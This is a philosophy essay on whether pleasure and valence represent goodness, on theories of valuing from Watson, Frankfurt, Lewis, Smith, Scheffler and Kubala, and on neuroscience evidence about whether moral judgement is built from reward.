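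Imperativists have a harder time with the argument from information. They can accept that valence carries information about adaptive value and add that it also contains a command, which would explain why pleasure and pain move people to act. Carruthers agrees that one signal could do both, but thinks the command is then unnecessary, because representations of value can feed into decisions, which produce intentions to act. He also points out that people stare at a gruesome accident because it is horrible, whereas the command "Less of me!" should make them look away. Barlassina could say that a separate urge makes them look, since he thinks most urges to act on the world don't come from valence. But that wouldn't explain why the horror itself attracts attention.

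Barlassina also admits that he doesn't know why evolution produced pleasure and pain if plain urges could have served the same purpose. Carruthers can explain this, because an animal that can compare the adaptive value of its options will tend to choose better. Overall, evaluativism seems to explain choice and learning better, and imperativism gives the simpler account of wanting a pain to stop.

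### Good for the organism

If Carruthers is right, feelings represent things as good, but in the sense of adaptive value rather than ethical value. He lists food, sex and signs of being liked or admired among the things that evolution has made rewarding for people. The donor's thank-you note is one such sign. The pleasure it produces could accurately represent a gain in the donor's standing even if the charity had wasted the money.

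Adaptive value isn't the same as what is good for the person. People enjoy rich food partly because eating it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but that enjoyment can now lead them to eat so much that it damages their health.

Carruthers also says that valence leads people to make judgements of goodness. Someone who looks forward to a slice of cake will tend to judge that eating it would be good. It is easy to equivocate here, since the feeling represents the cake as good in one sense and the judgement may use "good" in another. Judgements can also affect valence. A parachute jump is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper trusts the parachute, and a donor who becomes convinced that the health fund does more good may come to feel pleased by its receipts.

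*Schadenfreude*, pleasure at another person's misfortune, shows the difference between the two senses more clearly. Suppose a lecturer hears that her rival for a promotion broke down during an important talk. She feels a small thrill, but she also believes that her rival did nothing to deserve this, that what happened was bad, and that she is wrong to enjoy it.

On Carruthers's theory, her thrill represents her rival's humiliation as good in the adaptive sense. The feeling may well be accurate, because her own prospects have improved. Her judgement that the humiliation was bad may also be correct, since an event can improve her prospects and still be morally bad. She would go wrong only if she concluded that the humiliation was morally good because her feeling accurately represented it as good.

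If pleasure represented moral goodness, her thrill would be an illusion that her judgement corrects. That view is coherent, but Carruthers's argument doesn't support it. His argument depends on what valence has helped creatures to do, and a signal could help an animal survive and reproduce without reflecting anyone else's interests.

The lecturer may also feel ashamed of her pleasure. Carruthers discusses a general and a saint who both feel proud when a crowd applauds them. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified by his because he thinks a servant of God should be humble. The lecturer's judgement doesn't depend on her shame, though. She could be too tired or too jealous to feel any and still sincerely think that her pleasure was wrong.

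Imperativists would describe the thrill differently. Barlassina imagines two doctors looking at a terrible injury. Both see that it is bad, but one is horrified and the other, a sadist, enjoys the sight. On his theory, the sadist's experience calls for more of itself and does not represent the injury as good. The lecturer's thrill would then not evaluate the rival's misfortune, morally or otherwise. Whichever theory is right, a person can have the pleasure without making a moral judgement in its favour.

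### Two uses of "valence"

Carruthers and Barlassina disagree about what valence is, but both use the word for the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Byrnes instead uses it for a signal that determines whether a thought stays in mind, and perhaps leads to action, or gives way to another thought. For example, a person who is cold goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. The climb isn't pleasant, but the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence because it motivates them. Byrnes distinguishes this from pleasure and says it is closer to wanting.

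Byrnes adds that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence, and that this should sound almost tautological. It does in his sense of "valence", but a reader who takes the word to mean pleasantness will read this as the bold and probably false claim that people do only what they find pleasant to think about. Like "desire" in its broad sense, his "valence" leaves open whether the donor enjoys giving to the health fund.

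*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Barlassina, contains a more radical proposal. It starts from the widespread belief that valence is one kind of thing, the same in every emotion and every sense. Barlassina takes the case for this belief from earlier work by Carruthers. A single brain network seems to respond to very different pleasures, paracetamol dulls both physical and social pain, and people can weigh the pleasures of food against those of the intellect.

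The abstract cites evidence against this unity. Receptors in the nose are arranged in patches that respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant smells, and most of the brain activity that tracks the pleasantness of tastes is not shared with the activity that tracks the pleasantness of sights. Activity that looks like general valence occurs largely in the regions that neuroeconomists associate with subjective value. The abstract concludes that researchers have confused the pleasant or unpleasant character of experiences, which should be called "valence", with a general signal for comparing options, which is better called "value".

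As with the common currency, the overlap between brain regions is suggestive but not decisive. The paracetamol finding also needs an explanation if the felt side of valence is so closely tied to particular senses. Still, the proposal would affect Carruthers's argument, which relies heavily on valence's role in choice. If the signal that guides choice differs from felt pleasantness, his argument might establish what the signal represents but not what pleasantness is.

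## Valuing as considered judgement

A family values a clock because it belonged to a grandmother, and an auctioneer values the same clock at £200. The American philosopher John Dewey called the first kind of valuing *prizing*, which means holding something dear, and the second *appraising*, which means working out what something is worth by comparing it with other things and asking what it leads to.

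According to Eames, in *Value Theory*, Dewey grouped prizing with cherishing, admiring, relishing and enjoying. He called its earliest form "a dumb, formless experience of a thing as a good". He put believing in ghosts in the same class of immediate experiences, so he can hardly have thought that such an experience proves anything about its object.

A donor may prize gift A but, on appraisal, rank gift B higher. That appraisal might be no more than prizing with better information. An auctioneer, for example, needs to know only what buyers prize to calculate what an item will sell for. If considered judgement works the same way, people can use it to work out how to get what they already want, but not what is worth wanting.

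### Wanting without valuing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that judgement does more than this. He began with the puzzle that if freedom means being able to get what one wants, a kleptomaniac who steals on purpose is free, since he wanted to steal. Watson replied that "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most. The kleptomaniac gets what he desires most strongly, but his own will keeps him from what he values.

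This reply works only if valuing is different from strong desire. On the view Watson takes from Hume, a person comes to a decision with a set of wants and uses reason to calculate which action will best satisfy them. Reason doesn't determine the wants, just as the learning agents described earlier don't determine their reward function. On the view he takes from Plato, people also use reason to judge what is good and how good it is, and these judgements can move them to act. Watson defends a modest version of Plato's view, on which judgement is one of people's independent sources of motivation.

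He gives two examples of desire without any valuing. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother sees no value at all in drowning the child, not even a small good that larger evils outweigh.

Both urges pass in a moment, but Watson thinks a lasting desire could be just as foreign to a person's values. He imagines a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and compares him with someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life. The celibate sees some value in sex and so loses something by giving it up, while the other man thinks he loses nothing.

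One could object that there is always some reason to satisfy a desire, because an unsatisfied desire is unpleasant. Watson answers that the unpleasantness is a reason to get rid of the desire, which a tranquilliser or a cold shower would do as well. The itchy nose is an example.

*Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* defends a version of Stampe and Oddie's view that a desired thing appears good to the person who desires it. If that view is right, hitting the opponent seems good to the squash player for a second, and Watson was wrong to call desires "mute" about the good. But the player still doesn't judge that hitting him would be good, so the example still shows that someone can desire a thing without valuing it.

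Watson admits that people rarely desire something they see no good in. More often they value a thing but desire it out of proportion to its value. In the example of the two gifts, the donor thinks that paying a child's school fees is good, but feels more drawn to it than its place in the donor's ranking warrants.

We can't tell whether a desire is a value from its content alone. A person may want to eat because they are hungry, because they want to be well nourished, because eating is pleasant, or for all these reasons. For Watson, the difference is where the desire comes from. Two people might both want to send £50 to the health fund, one because they judge that it will do the most good and the other because they can't say no to anyone who comes to the door.

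### What counts as a person's values

Watson suggests that people's values are the principles and ends they would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. He concedes that hardly anybody has a complete plan for such a life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

A person's *valuational system*, as he calls it, is the set of considerations that, given their factual beliefs, lead them to conclude "all things considered, this is the thing for me to do." Their *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move them to act. People are free to the extent that what settles their judgement also settles what they do.

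The definition mentions a cool moment because desire can bias judgement. Someone may sincerely call a thing worthwhile during a craving, even though they denied it an hour before and will deny it again an hour later. The belief that food is worth eating when one is hungry is different, because people hold it even when they are full.

On Watson's view, the two systems must overlap, because to value something is partly to want it. If someone's supposed value never inclined them to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against their having it. Considered valuing, as defined earlier, is close to Watson's notion but does not require any such inclination.

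Some of the things people value also depend on appetite. Watson points out that if nobody felt hunger, nobody would think of good meals as part of a good life, and the same goes for sex. People think it would be a loss to have no appetite and live on tasteless capsules, so they value more than enjoying dinner when they happen to be hungry. A considered value can therefore depend on an appetite that no judgement produced, although a person can have the appetite without the value, as the man who fears the devil does.

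### Wanting to want

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt tried to explain the same conflicts using desires alone. People have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. A *second-order volition* is a wish to be moved to act by a particular desire, and Frankfurt called a creature with no such wishes a *wanton*.

Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain, and a willing addict, who is content with his craving. Scanlon explains that, for Frankfurt, the willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on.

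Watson objected that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires, but doesn't explain why any of them should represent the person more than the others do. Someone could be a wanton about second-order volitions too, and not care which of them prevailed. Adding third-order desires raises the same question.

Frankfurt had tried to stop this regress by saying that a person can commit decisively to a desire, so that no further question arises at any higher level. Watson thought this arbitrary, unless the commitment alone was enough to stop the regress, in which case the levels were unnecessary. He thought people can commit directly to a course of action, and usually do. They ask what is most worth doing, and sometimes settle on something they had never wanted before. Their reasons for doing it are then also reasons for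 wanting the desire to do it to prevail.

In later work, Frankfurt required the person to identify wholeheartedly with the higher-order desire. In the version discussed in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), the person must also be satisfied with it. This stops the regress, but people can be satisfied with a desire because they are too tired to question it.

Higher-order desires can also come from upbringing. *Wanting to want*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes Larry, who grew up believing that homosexuality is wrong and desperately wants to stop desiring his friend Ted. One suggestion is that Larry really wants to do the right thing but is mistaken about what that is. If so, he would stop wishing to be rid of the desire once he corrected the mistake. This supports Watson, because Larry's higher-order desire depends on his judgement. If the wish outlasted the belief, it would represent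 Larry no better than the desire it opposes.

### From valuing to value

David Lewis adopted Frankfurt's idea and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, held that valuing something is desiring to desire it. On this view, valuing is a kind of desire, but an addict can still crave a drug without valuing it.

Lewis's formula, that to value something is to desire to desire it, may be too simple. Frankfurt described a man who is curious about addiction and wants to crave heroin without wanting to act on the craving. He desires to desire heroin, but it would be odd to say that he values it. A defender of Lewis could add that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake, not out of curiosity.

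Lewis (1999) defines value in terms of valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, he proposes that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. On his account, to value something is to want to want it, so values are whatever we would want to want under ideal conditions. John Stuart Mill's critics accuse him of going straight from what people desire to what is desirable, but Lewis also requires that people want to have the desire and that conditions are ideal.

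Lewis's ideal conditions are "full imaginative acquaintance". To find out whether a life of solitary scholarship is valuable, a person has to imagine it vividly, including its tedium, and see whether they want to want it. It may be impossible to do this for several very different goods at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis could therefore let each good have its own ideal conditions, which fits his view that there are many values and no single measure of them.

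Lewis's definition is a version of the ethical bridge, the claim that what people judge on reflection to matter more does matter more. Under the crude form of the bridge, the slaveholder was right by definition. On Lewis's version he could be wrong, because he had probably never fully imagined an enslaved person's life. If he had, and still wanted to want slaves, whether he was wrong would depend largely on who "we" are, one of five questions that Lewis says his definition raises. Lewis concedes that the theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different dispositions would have made different things valuable.

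Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that Lewis captured the ordinary concept of value. Lewis argued that people looking for values rightly ignore the possibility that these might differ from what we are disposed to value, because no such possibility exists. He challenged critics to describe a specific exception in convincing detail. Svavarsdóttir mentions someone who cares about having spotlessly clean surroundings but doubts that cleanliness has much value. She then draws on theology for the detail Lewis wanted. A believer can coherently think, for example, that God's plan gives value to something no human being would want to want, however well they imagined it.

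The cleanliness example is weaker than the theological one, since the person may not want to want a spotless house. Svavarsdóttir adds that Lewis's theory might still work as a proposal for changing the concept. People would then ask whether something is valuable in order to go through the imagining and feeling for themselves, rather than to learn a fact about their own dispositions, which an oracle could tell them. Similarly, readers of a thriller don't want to be told the murderer's name on page one.

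### Valuing as a belief

Lewis's paper appeared in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* alongside papers by Michael Smith and Johnston. Smith came to hold that to value something is to believe it valuable. According to Kubala's *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017), Lewis thought any such account circular unless it explains what believing something valuable consists in. Smith's explanation is roughly that people believe something valuable when they believe they would desire it if they were fully rational. On this view, the man who stays under the blankets past his alarm values getting up because he believes he would want to if he were fully rational.

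In the symposium, Smith tries to explain how a belief of this kind could be connected with motivation, given that believing and wanting are different states. He answers that people who judge an action desirable but have no desire to do it are to that extent irrational. Tiredness, despair and apathy can all break the connection, just as exhaustion can keep people from drawing obvious conclusions from what they believe.

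Philippa Foot questioned whether moral judgements have any such connection with reason. People aren't irrational if they recognise a rule of etiquette, such as replying in the third person to a letter written in the third person, but don't care about it. She thought that moral people might simply love justice, as the citizens of Leningrad loved the city they defended during the siege. Smith replies that a Leningrader doesn't think a Berliner is mistaken to love Berlin, whereas someone who cares about justice thinks a person who cares only for himself is mistaken. That thought makes sense only if there are reasons for caring about justice that would persuade any rational creature.

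The reply shows how people think about justice, but Smith is explicit that it doesn't show they are right. If no principles of reason favour, say, relieving other people's pain, then all claims that an action is right in his sense are false. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) also says that his book *The Moral Problem* was wrong about what makes intrinsic desires open to reasoned criticism. He now looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

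Holton offered the Muggletonians, an English religious sect, as a counterexample to the definition. They believed that following reason led to evil, and that if they became fully rational they would become Satan and blaspheme against God, yet they didn't value blasphemy. John Bigelow and Smith replied that Holton had read the position too rationalistically. That may be fair, but the more Bigelow and Smith build into "fully rational", the closer it comes to meaning "wanting what one ought to want", which again opens the definition to Lewis's charge of circularity.

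Even so, the belief account does better than Lewis's in one respect. Smith points out that how certain someone is of a value judgement can vary independently of how important they take the thing to be. Someone may be only half sure that shrimps can suffer, but think that if they can, it matters enormously. The same person may be certain that punctuality matters, but think it matters only a little. A single desire has only one strength, which can't express both certainty and importance.

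A follower of Lewis could treat the first judgement as a weak desire to have a strong desire, and the second as a strong desire to have a weak one. But the strength of a higher-order desire doesn't always reflect how certain the person is. Someone convinced that shrimp suffer terribly might have only a weak desire to care, because caring would make many meals less enjoyable.

### Judgement together with feeling

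Samuel Scheffler thinks that belief is only part of valuing. Kubala illustrates Scheffler's four conditions with the example of opera. People who value going to the opera for its own sake believe that it is worthwhile. They are prone to certain emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment at a cancelled performance. They experience these emotions as appropriate, and are not embarrassed by their tears. They also treat opera as giving them reasons for action, for example when they plan a free evening.

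One argument for adding the last three conditions is that people can believe something is valuable without valuing it. Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur* describes a music lover who takes a class, goes to several death metal concerts and accepts that death metal is good, but decides it isn't worth the headaches and never listens to it again. Kubala adds that people's limited time and emotion restrict how many things they can value, but not how many they can judge valuable. Watson himself wrote in 1987 that *Free Agency* had confused valuing something with judging it good.

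Kubala goes further and argues that valuing something also doesn't require believing it valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional football is a waste of time, then lives in Munich during the 2008 European Championship. Rafael starts watching matches, is dejected when Germany loses the final, and finds his dejection perfectly appropriate. He still says that following football isn't worthwhile. But if he keeps watching after the tournament, it is hard to maintain that he valued only the party atmosphere, and Kubala concludes that he values football.

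A defender of Scheffler could say that Rafael unconsciously believes football is good. Kubala replies that the only evidence for this belief would be the emotions and habits it is supposed to explain. This seems right. Rafael's attachment is more than a passing urge, but it is not valuing in the sense of considered judgement, since he won't defend football when asked.

Zhang argues that judgement, desire and emotion must also share the same reasons. Someone who eats an ice cream sandwich to win a bet, and also thinks ice cream sandwiches are delicious, has both the desire and the favourable judgement. But she doesn't value them, because she would hardly ever buy one for the reasons she thinks make them good. Similarly, a donor might sincerely judge that the health fund does the most good but give to it only to impress a colleague.

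### Three cases

The accounts differ most clearly over people whose judgement, feeling and motivation don't match. The first of the three people below judges that distant strangers matter but feels nothing for them. The second is an addict who wants to quit. The third grew up believing that divorce is always wrong and no longer believes it, but still recoils from the idea of ending an unhappy marriage.

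| Account | Values the strangers' welfare? | Values the drug? | Values staying married? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson in 1975 | Yes, if the judgement has some grip on motivation | No | No |
| Lewis, after Frankfurt | Yes, if they want to want to help | No | Only if they want to want to stay |
| Smith | Yes | No | No |
| Scheffler | No, although they believe it valuable | No | No |
| Kubala | No | No, if the craving feels out of place | Only if the aversion feels appropriate |

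A person can feel nothing for strangers and still help them, for example by giving to a health fund every month by standing order, with no more emotion than when paying the water bill. This person's judgement motivates them, as Watson required in 1975, and Smith would not consider them irrational, since he requires desire but not emotion.

Another person says the same things about strangers but never helps them, even when it would be easy. On Watson's early view, this would be a reason to doubt that they have the value. Smith could say that they have it but are irrational, in the same way as some patients with brain damage who judge sensibly but aren't moved by their judgements.

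To tell whether someone values helping, Lewis would ask whether they want to have the desire to help. A nurse in a refugee camp may not want to grieve for every patient, but she can still want to have the desire to help them.

Scheffler's account fits the way people talk about friendship. It would be strange to say "I value our friendship" while being incapable of pleasure or sadness about the friend. The account fits strangers less well. Nobody can feel something for each of several billion people, but someone can still treat them all as mattering, and that attitude seems to deserve a name. Considered valuing, as defined earlier, includes this person as long as they would defend the judgement on reflection, so it is closer to what Scheffler calls believing valuable than to what he calls valuing.

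All the accounts can agree that the unwilling addict doesn't value the drug, but it is harder to say what shows that he values being sober. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan recalls repeatedly using after sincerely telling himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to. Going to a professional and admitting the problem is also action, and it is hard to explain unless his judgement sometimes motivated him, even though his drug-taking alone would suggest that it never did.

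At the height of a craving, an addict may sincerely say that the drug is worth it. Watson would disregard this and ask again in a cool moment. Lewis can't do so as easily, because fully imagining the drug's effects might bring back the craving, and with it the wish to go on craving. Cool moments can also mislead, since someone who feels well may forget how bad withdrawal is. But most addicts who want to quit have considered the question both while craving and while calm, which gives their considered judgement more authority than one made in a single calm moment.

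The aversion to divorce is harder to classify because it resembles a moral judgement. It comes with guilt, and people express it in moral language, such as by calling divorce wicked. Watson compares it to the superego, Freud's name for the inner voice of parents and society, and says that a person can be as estranged from this voice as from an appetite. Since the aversion now comes only from upbringing, it isn't a value. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* calls such desires "alien". They seem to arise from outside the self, and people typically try not to be controlled by them.

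Upbringing alone can't disqualify the aversion, because it also shapes most people's considered judgements. Someone who learned honesty from their parents and would defend it today values honesty. The aversion fails Watson's test because the person no longer holds a judgement that supports it. Zhang discusses a harder case from the philosopher Susan Wolf, in which Jojo learns cruelty from his father, a dictator, and sincerely judges it to be good. If his indoctrination left him unable to examine what he had learned, Zhang would say that Jojo values cruelty but that the value is not his own.

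On Lewis's account, whether the person values staying married depends on whether they want to have their aversion to divorce. If they wish the aversion would go away, they don't value staying married. But their upbringing may also have left them wanting to be the kind of person who could never leave. By Lewis's formula, they would then value staying married, even though they see no justification for it. Watson made this objection to Frankfurt, and here it seems decisive against treating the formula as an account of considered valuing.

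In Kubala's account, whether the person values staying married depends on how the guilt feels. If it seems to them like a leftover from childhood, they don't value staying married. If it seems deserved, and they keep treating the marriage as a reason to stay, they may value staying married in Kubala's sense without believing that staying has any value. Guilt often seems deserved while it lasts, so Kubala might have to count many leftover aversions as valuing.

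Readers' verdicts on the case may also depend on what they think of divorce. In *Lovers of the Good*, Kauppinen (2006) discusses experimental work by Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder, who argue that moral considerations play a role in the ordinary concept of valuing. If they are right, a reader who thinks marriage should be permanent may be more inclined to say that this person still values it deep down, while a reader who thinks the marriage should end may see only a bad habit. They could disagree in this way even if they accepted the same description of the person's feelings and beliefs.

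## Is considered judgement built from reward?

Brain science gives some reason to doubt Watson's view that judgements of what is good can move people independently of appetite. A donor uses their brain to work out that gift B does more good than gift A. If everything in that brain works through reward and valence, the judgement in favour of B may be the same kind of pull as that of the photograph.

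### Reflection as more of the same

Byrnes uses "valence" for the signal that keeps a thought in mind or lets another replace it. He considers valence the substance of all normativity in the brain, meaning every assessment of what would be good or what one should do. When someone in bed thinks "I'm going to get up", the valence of that thought is in effect a snap judgement of the plan. They can think it over and change their mind, but for Byrnes, thinking it over is the same kind of process, a series of further thoughts that each carry their own snap judgement.

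This seems to leave out people who disown their desires, such as a smoker who wants to quit. Byrnes answers that people also have thoughts about their own urges, and that these thoughts have valence too. The smoker notices that the urge to smoke keeps getting in the way of quitting, and comes to dislike it. An urge is *ego-dystonic* if the person would rather not have it, and *ego-syntonic* if it fits the person they want to be, as an inclination to honesty usually does. Seeming honest therefore adds some valence to a plan, though often less than the plan's more vivid features do. If Byrnes is right, the endorsement that Frankfurt and Lewis treat as central to valuing is ordinary liking directed at one's own mind.

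Byrnes describes moral reasoning in the same way. A person sits in an armchair, trying to work out the right thing to do. They picture a child suffering, tell themselves not to rush, and wonder what their friends would think if they could read minds. Each thought has a valence, and some of the resulting preferences conflict. As the person keeps thinking, both their beliefs and their desires shift. Without valence, they would have no reason to start thinking about the question. Byrnes imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops. When they ask why, his only answer is that the number would otherwise be odd, and they still don't care.

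All this valence comes, directly or indirectly, from innate drives, which Byrnes pictures as small, genetically specified circuits that respond to things like pain, food and admiration. He distinguishes drives from goals. A drive only produces a signal in certain situations, whereas people form a goal, such as getting out of debt, from concepts they have learned.

### Valuationism and the reward theory of desire

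Sripada calls his own version of the challenge *valuationism*. The University of Oslo's abstract of his talk, *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, states without exceptions that agents always act on the basis of value representations. These are roughly measures of how good or bad each option is, made on a single scale and without concepts. In his 2026 article, he thinks a common currency of value applies very broadly, but he allows that there may be important exceptions and treats its existence as an empirical claim that could be false. He also defines value by its role in choice and leaves aside its links with pleasure. A valuationist can therefore accept that the donor gives to the health fund without feeling any warm glow.

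Sripada's account of competition between systems in the brain suggests how a reward-based account might include reflection. Suppose one system estimates that option A is worth 12 and option B is worth 4, while another has learned through practice to recommend B and gives no estimates. Their outputs can't be compared directly, so Sripada proposes that the brain compares the systems themselves, by how accurate each has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes. In the donor's case, habit might recommend the gift that brings a photograph, while slow deliberation might recommend the gift to the health fund. The donor would follow deliberation if its record were good enough. But "accurate" here means good at finding the options with the highest expected reward, so reflection would have authority over the donor's choices because of its record of finding reward.

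Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, defends the related thesis that minds constantly assess things as better or worse, as well as representing how they are. In one of her examples, experimenters show a different picture to each eye. People see the two pictures alternately, and a picture they associate with reward tends to be seen first or for longer. Haas declines to claim that valuation guides all selection in the mind, since a single counterexample would refute that. She also declines to claim that it comes before perception and thought, partly because a theory that can redescribe any behaviour as maximizing reward is hard to test. She treats valuation as *subpersonal*, meaning that it is a mechanism in the person rather than something the person does. She thinks it very likely plays a part in what people experience as valuing, but does not equate the two.

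Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) defends a theory of desire that starts from the same brain systems, and Schroeder later defended it with Nomy Arpaly. On their *reward theory*, people desire something for its own sake when their representation of it helps to produce the signal that drives reward-based learning. Pleasure and action are typical effects of the desire, but neither is the desire itself. The donor could therefore desire the health of strangers while feeling very little about it, as long as the thought of their health helps to produce the learning signal in the right way.

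This theory of desire challenges considered judgement only if we also assume that judgement moves people through desire. Schroeder and Arpaly think that people who act for moral reasons act on desires, but also that a good person desires what is in fact right or good. Their theory explains what makes this a desire, but they need ethics to determine what is right.

### Lives and money in the scanner

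The best-known evidence that moral judgement uses general valuation circuits comes from Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms to Integrate Representations of Probability*. They scanned 34 people making hypothetical choices about whether to sacrifice one life to save a group, and varied the size of the group and the chance that its members would die without the sacrifice. Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making* describes two of the cases. Nearly everyone would sacrifice the one person when 40 people faced a 95% chance of death, but participants were evenly divided when 15 people faced a 50% chance. The expected deaths are 38 in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

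Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum tracked these expected numbers of lives. Both regions also respond to the value of money and snacks. In the Harvard Gazette (2010), Shenhav suggests that people make life-and-death decisions with brain structures that first evolved for more basic choices, such as how to get calories.

In *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021) object that brain activity tracking the expected number of deaths doesn't reveal anyone's own moral valuation, because that number is the same for everyone who reads the case, however much they care. They asked 25 students in Zurich whether to end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save between one and ten other people. The patient's past ranged from no criminal record to serial murder. In a parallel task, the same students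 chose between 20 Swiss francs now and a later sum of up to 120 francs.

They modelled the value of saving the group as

n / (1 + kD)

where *n* is the number of people saved, *D* depends on the student's own rating of the patient's past, and *k* measures how strongly that student discounts the lives saved because of it. Estimates of *k* ran from 0.093 to 7.08. If ten people could be saved and *D* were 10, the gain would be worth about 5.2 to the student with the lowest *k* and 0.14 to the student with the highest. A model of the same form, with waiting time in place of *D*, fitted the choices about money.

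The value of money correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, as expected. The value of not harming the patient correlated with activity elsewhere, including the right temporo-parietal junction, which other studies connect with understanding people's intentions. Ugazio and colleagues found no region that tracked both kinds of subjective value, and a student's discounting of money didn't predict their discounting of lives (the correlation was −0.05). But activity that rose with the value of saving the larger group didn't differ reliably from activity for money, which fits Shenhav and Greene's result. People may use general valuation processes to count lives, even if their reluctance to kill someone doesn't rely on those processes.

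The study had only 25 participants, so its failure to find an overlap is weak evidence that there is none. The tasks also differed in more than morality, since only one involved other people. Reviewers also disagree. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* asserts that a single general system encodes moral and nonmoral values, but adds that moral decisions also need regions outside that system. *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, which pools earlier scanning studies, reports that moral, risky and ambiguous choices engage different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex.

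Molly Crockett and colleagues (2017) studied choices in which morality and money conflict. Their 28 participants could earn more by accepting painful shocks, either for themselves or for someone else. Most required more money to accept shocks for the other person than for themselves. The stronger this preference, the less the dorsal striatum, part of the reward system, responded to money gained by harming the other person. The strength of the brain's response to the other person's pain predicted behaviour poorly. In the temporo-parietal junction, it had almost no relation to how much people would pay to spare others (a correlation of −0.14).

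The lateral prefrontal cortex tracked how blameworthy a harmful choice was, and its connection with the striatum changed during moral decisions. Crockett and colleagues suggest that this region reduces the value of ill-gotten money. Ray Dolan, the senior author, says in Neuroscience News' *Ill Gotten Gains Are Worth Less in the Brain* that the values behind people's decisions "respond flexibly to moral consequences".

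If so, the experiment counts against the view that reward explains judgement and never the reverse, because a sense of blame seems to change the response to reward. But a scanner records which regions are active together and can't establish which influences which. The participants could also have learned what is blameworthy through earlier punishment. Ugazio and colleagues add that every choice in such experiments sets pain against profit, so the activity may reflect the value of money in a moral setting rather than moral value itself.

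### Patients who know better

Brain injuries, unlike scans, can show whether a person needs a particular brain region to make judgements. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex keep their moral judgement but lose the motivation that normally comes with it. They can still say what someone ought to do in a situation described to them. But they often behave irresponsibly in their own lives, and they show little of the bodily arousal that other people do when they see emotionally charged pictures.

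On Roskies's reading, moral judgement can survive the loss of a brain region central to the valuation system. If that is right, it also counts against Watson's early view that a person's values must motivate them to some degree.

The patients may no longer judge in the full sense. They might be repeating what they learned before the injury, as someone who has lost their sense of smell can still say that roses smell sweet. And a correct answer about an imaginary stranger doesn't show that the patient thinks "I ought not to do this" when about to do it.

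Roskies can reply that people who repeat a moral rule, apply it to new cases and give reasons for it would normally count as believing it. Denying that they believe it merely because it doesn't motivate them assumes that judgement must motivate, which is the point in dispute. This reply seems fair for patients who can handle unfamiliar cases, but it is less convincing for judgements about their own conduct.

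Ugazio and colleagues note that studies of patients with prefrontal damage found altered moral judgements as well as altered behaviour, so these patients also don't clearly show a loss of motivation with judgement intact. None of the studies established whether the change came from moral valuation or from a more general difficulty, such as trouble using emotional feedback when planning. Since the ventral striatum and other valuation regions can survive the injury, a follower of Byrnes could argue that enough valence remains for judging but too little for acting.

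Something similar may happen in people without brain damage. PsyPost's *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain* describes research on people who don't live by their own moral standards. Zhang, one of the researchers, thinks they know their principles but fail to apply them to their own choices. This interpretation is based on weak connections between brain regions, and self-serving excuses might explain the behaviour instead.

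### Atoms and bacteria

Suppose the donor concludes that gift B matters more than gift A. The *realisation claim* is that valuation circuits carry out this judgement. The *causal claim* is that innate drives and past rewards explain why the donor judges this way. The *content claim* is that "B matters more" means only that B promises more reward. People who say that values "are just" reward usually present evidence for the realisation claim or the causal claim as support for the content claim.

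The evidence for realisation is fairly good for some parts of moral judgement, such as weighing numbers and probabilities, and mixed for the rest. The evidence is stronger for action than for judgement, since even the cases of Roskies's patients suggest that people need these circuits to act on what they think.

Brain scans of adults making choices are weak evidence for or against the causal claim, because they don't show how those adults came to judge as they do. Psychopathy is more relevant. Some researchers trace it to trouble in learning which actions have bad outcomes, and at least some psychopaths fail to distinguish a rule a teacher could lift, such as one against talking out of turn, from a rule against hitting. Haas reasons that if psychopathy is a disorder of valuation and not only of empathy, psychopaths should also make poor decisions about money, and she cites a gambling task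 in which they did. This suggests that learning from good and bad outcomes helps to form moral judgement.

Learning how other people behave can also change how someone values an option. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) had participants play a cheating game among honest and dishonest players. Participants cheated more once they learned that others did, and in the model that best explained their choices, this knowledge biased how they valued cheating. Their established preferences didn't change, so a temporary shift in valuation doesn't require a change in those preferences.

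None of this supports the content claim, and Byrnes's own comparison shows why. He says that all bacteria are made of atoms, and that nobody could understand bacteria without knowing about atoms. But someone who knew only about atoms would still have a lot to learn about bacteria. Similarly, every step of the donor's reasoning could be made of valence without the reasoning being about valence. Pythagoras's theorem is about triangles even if a schoolchild learns it for a teacher's praise, using a brain that runs on reward throughout.

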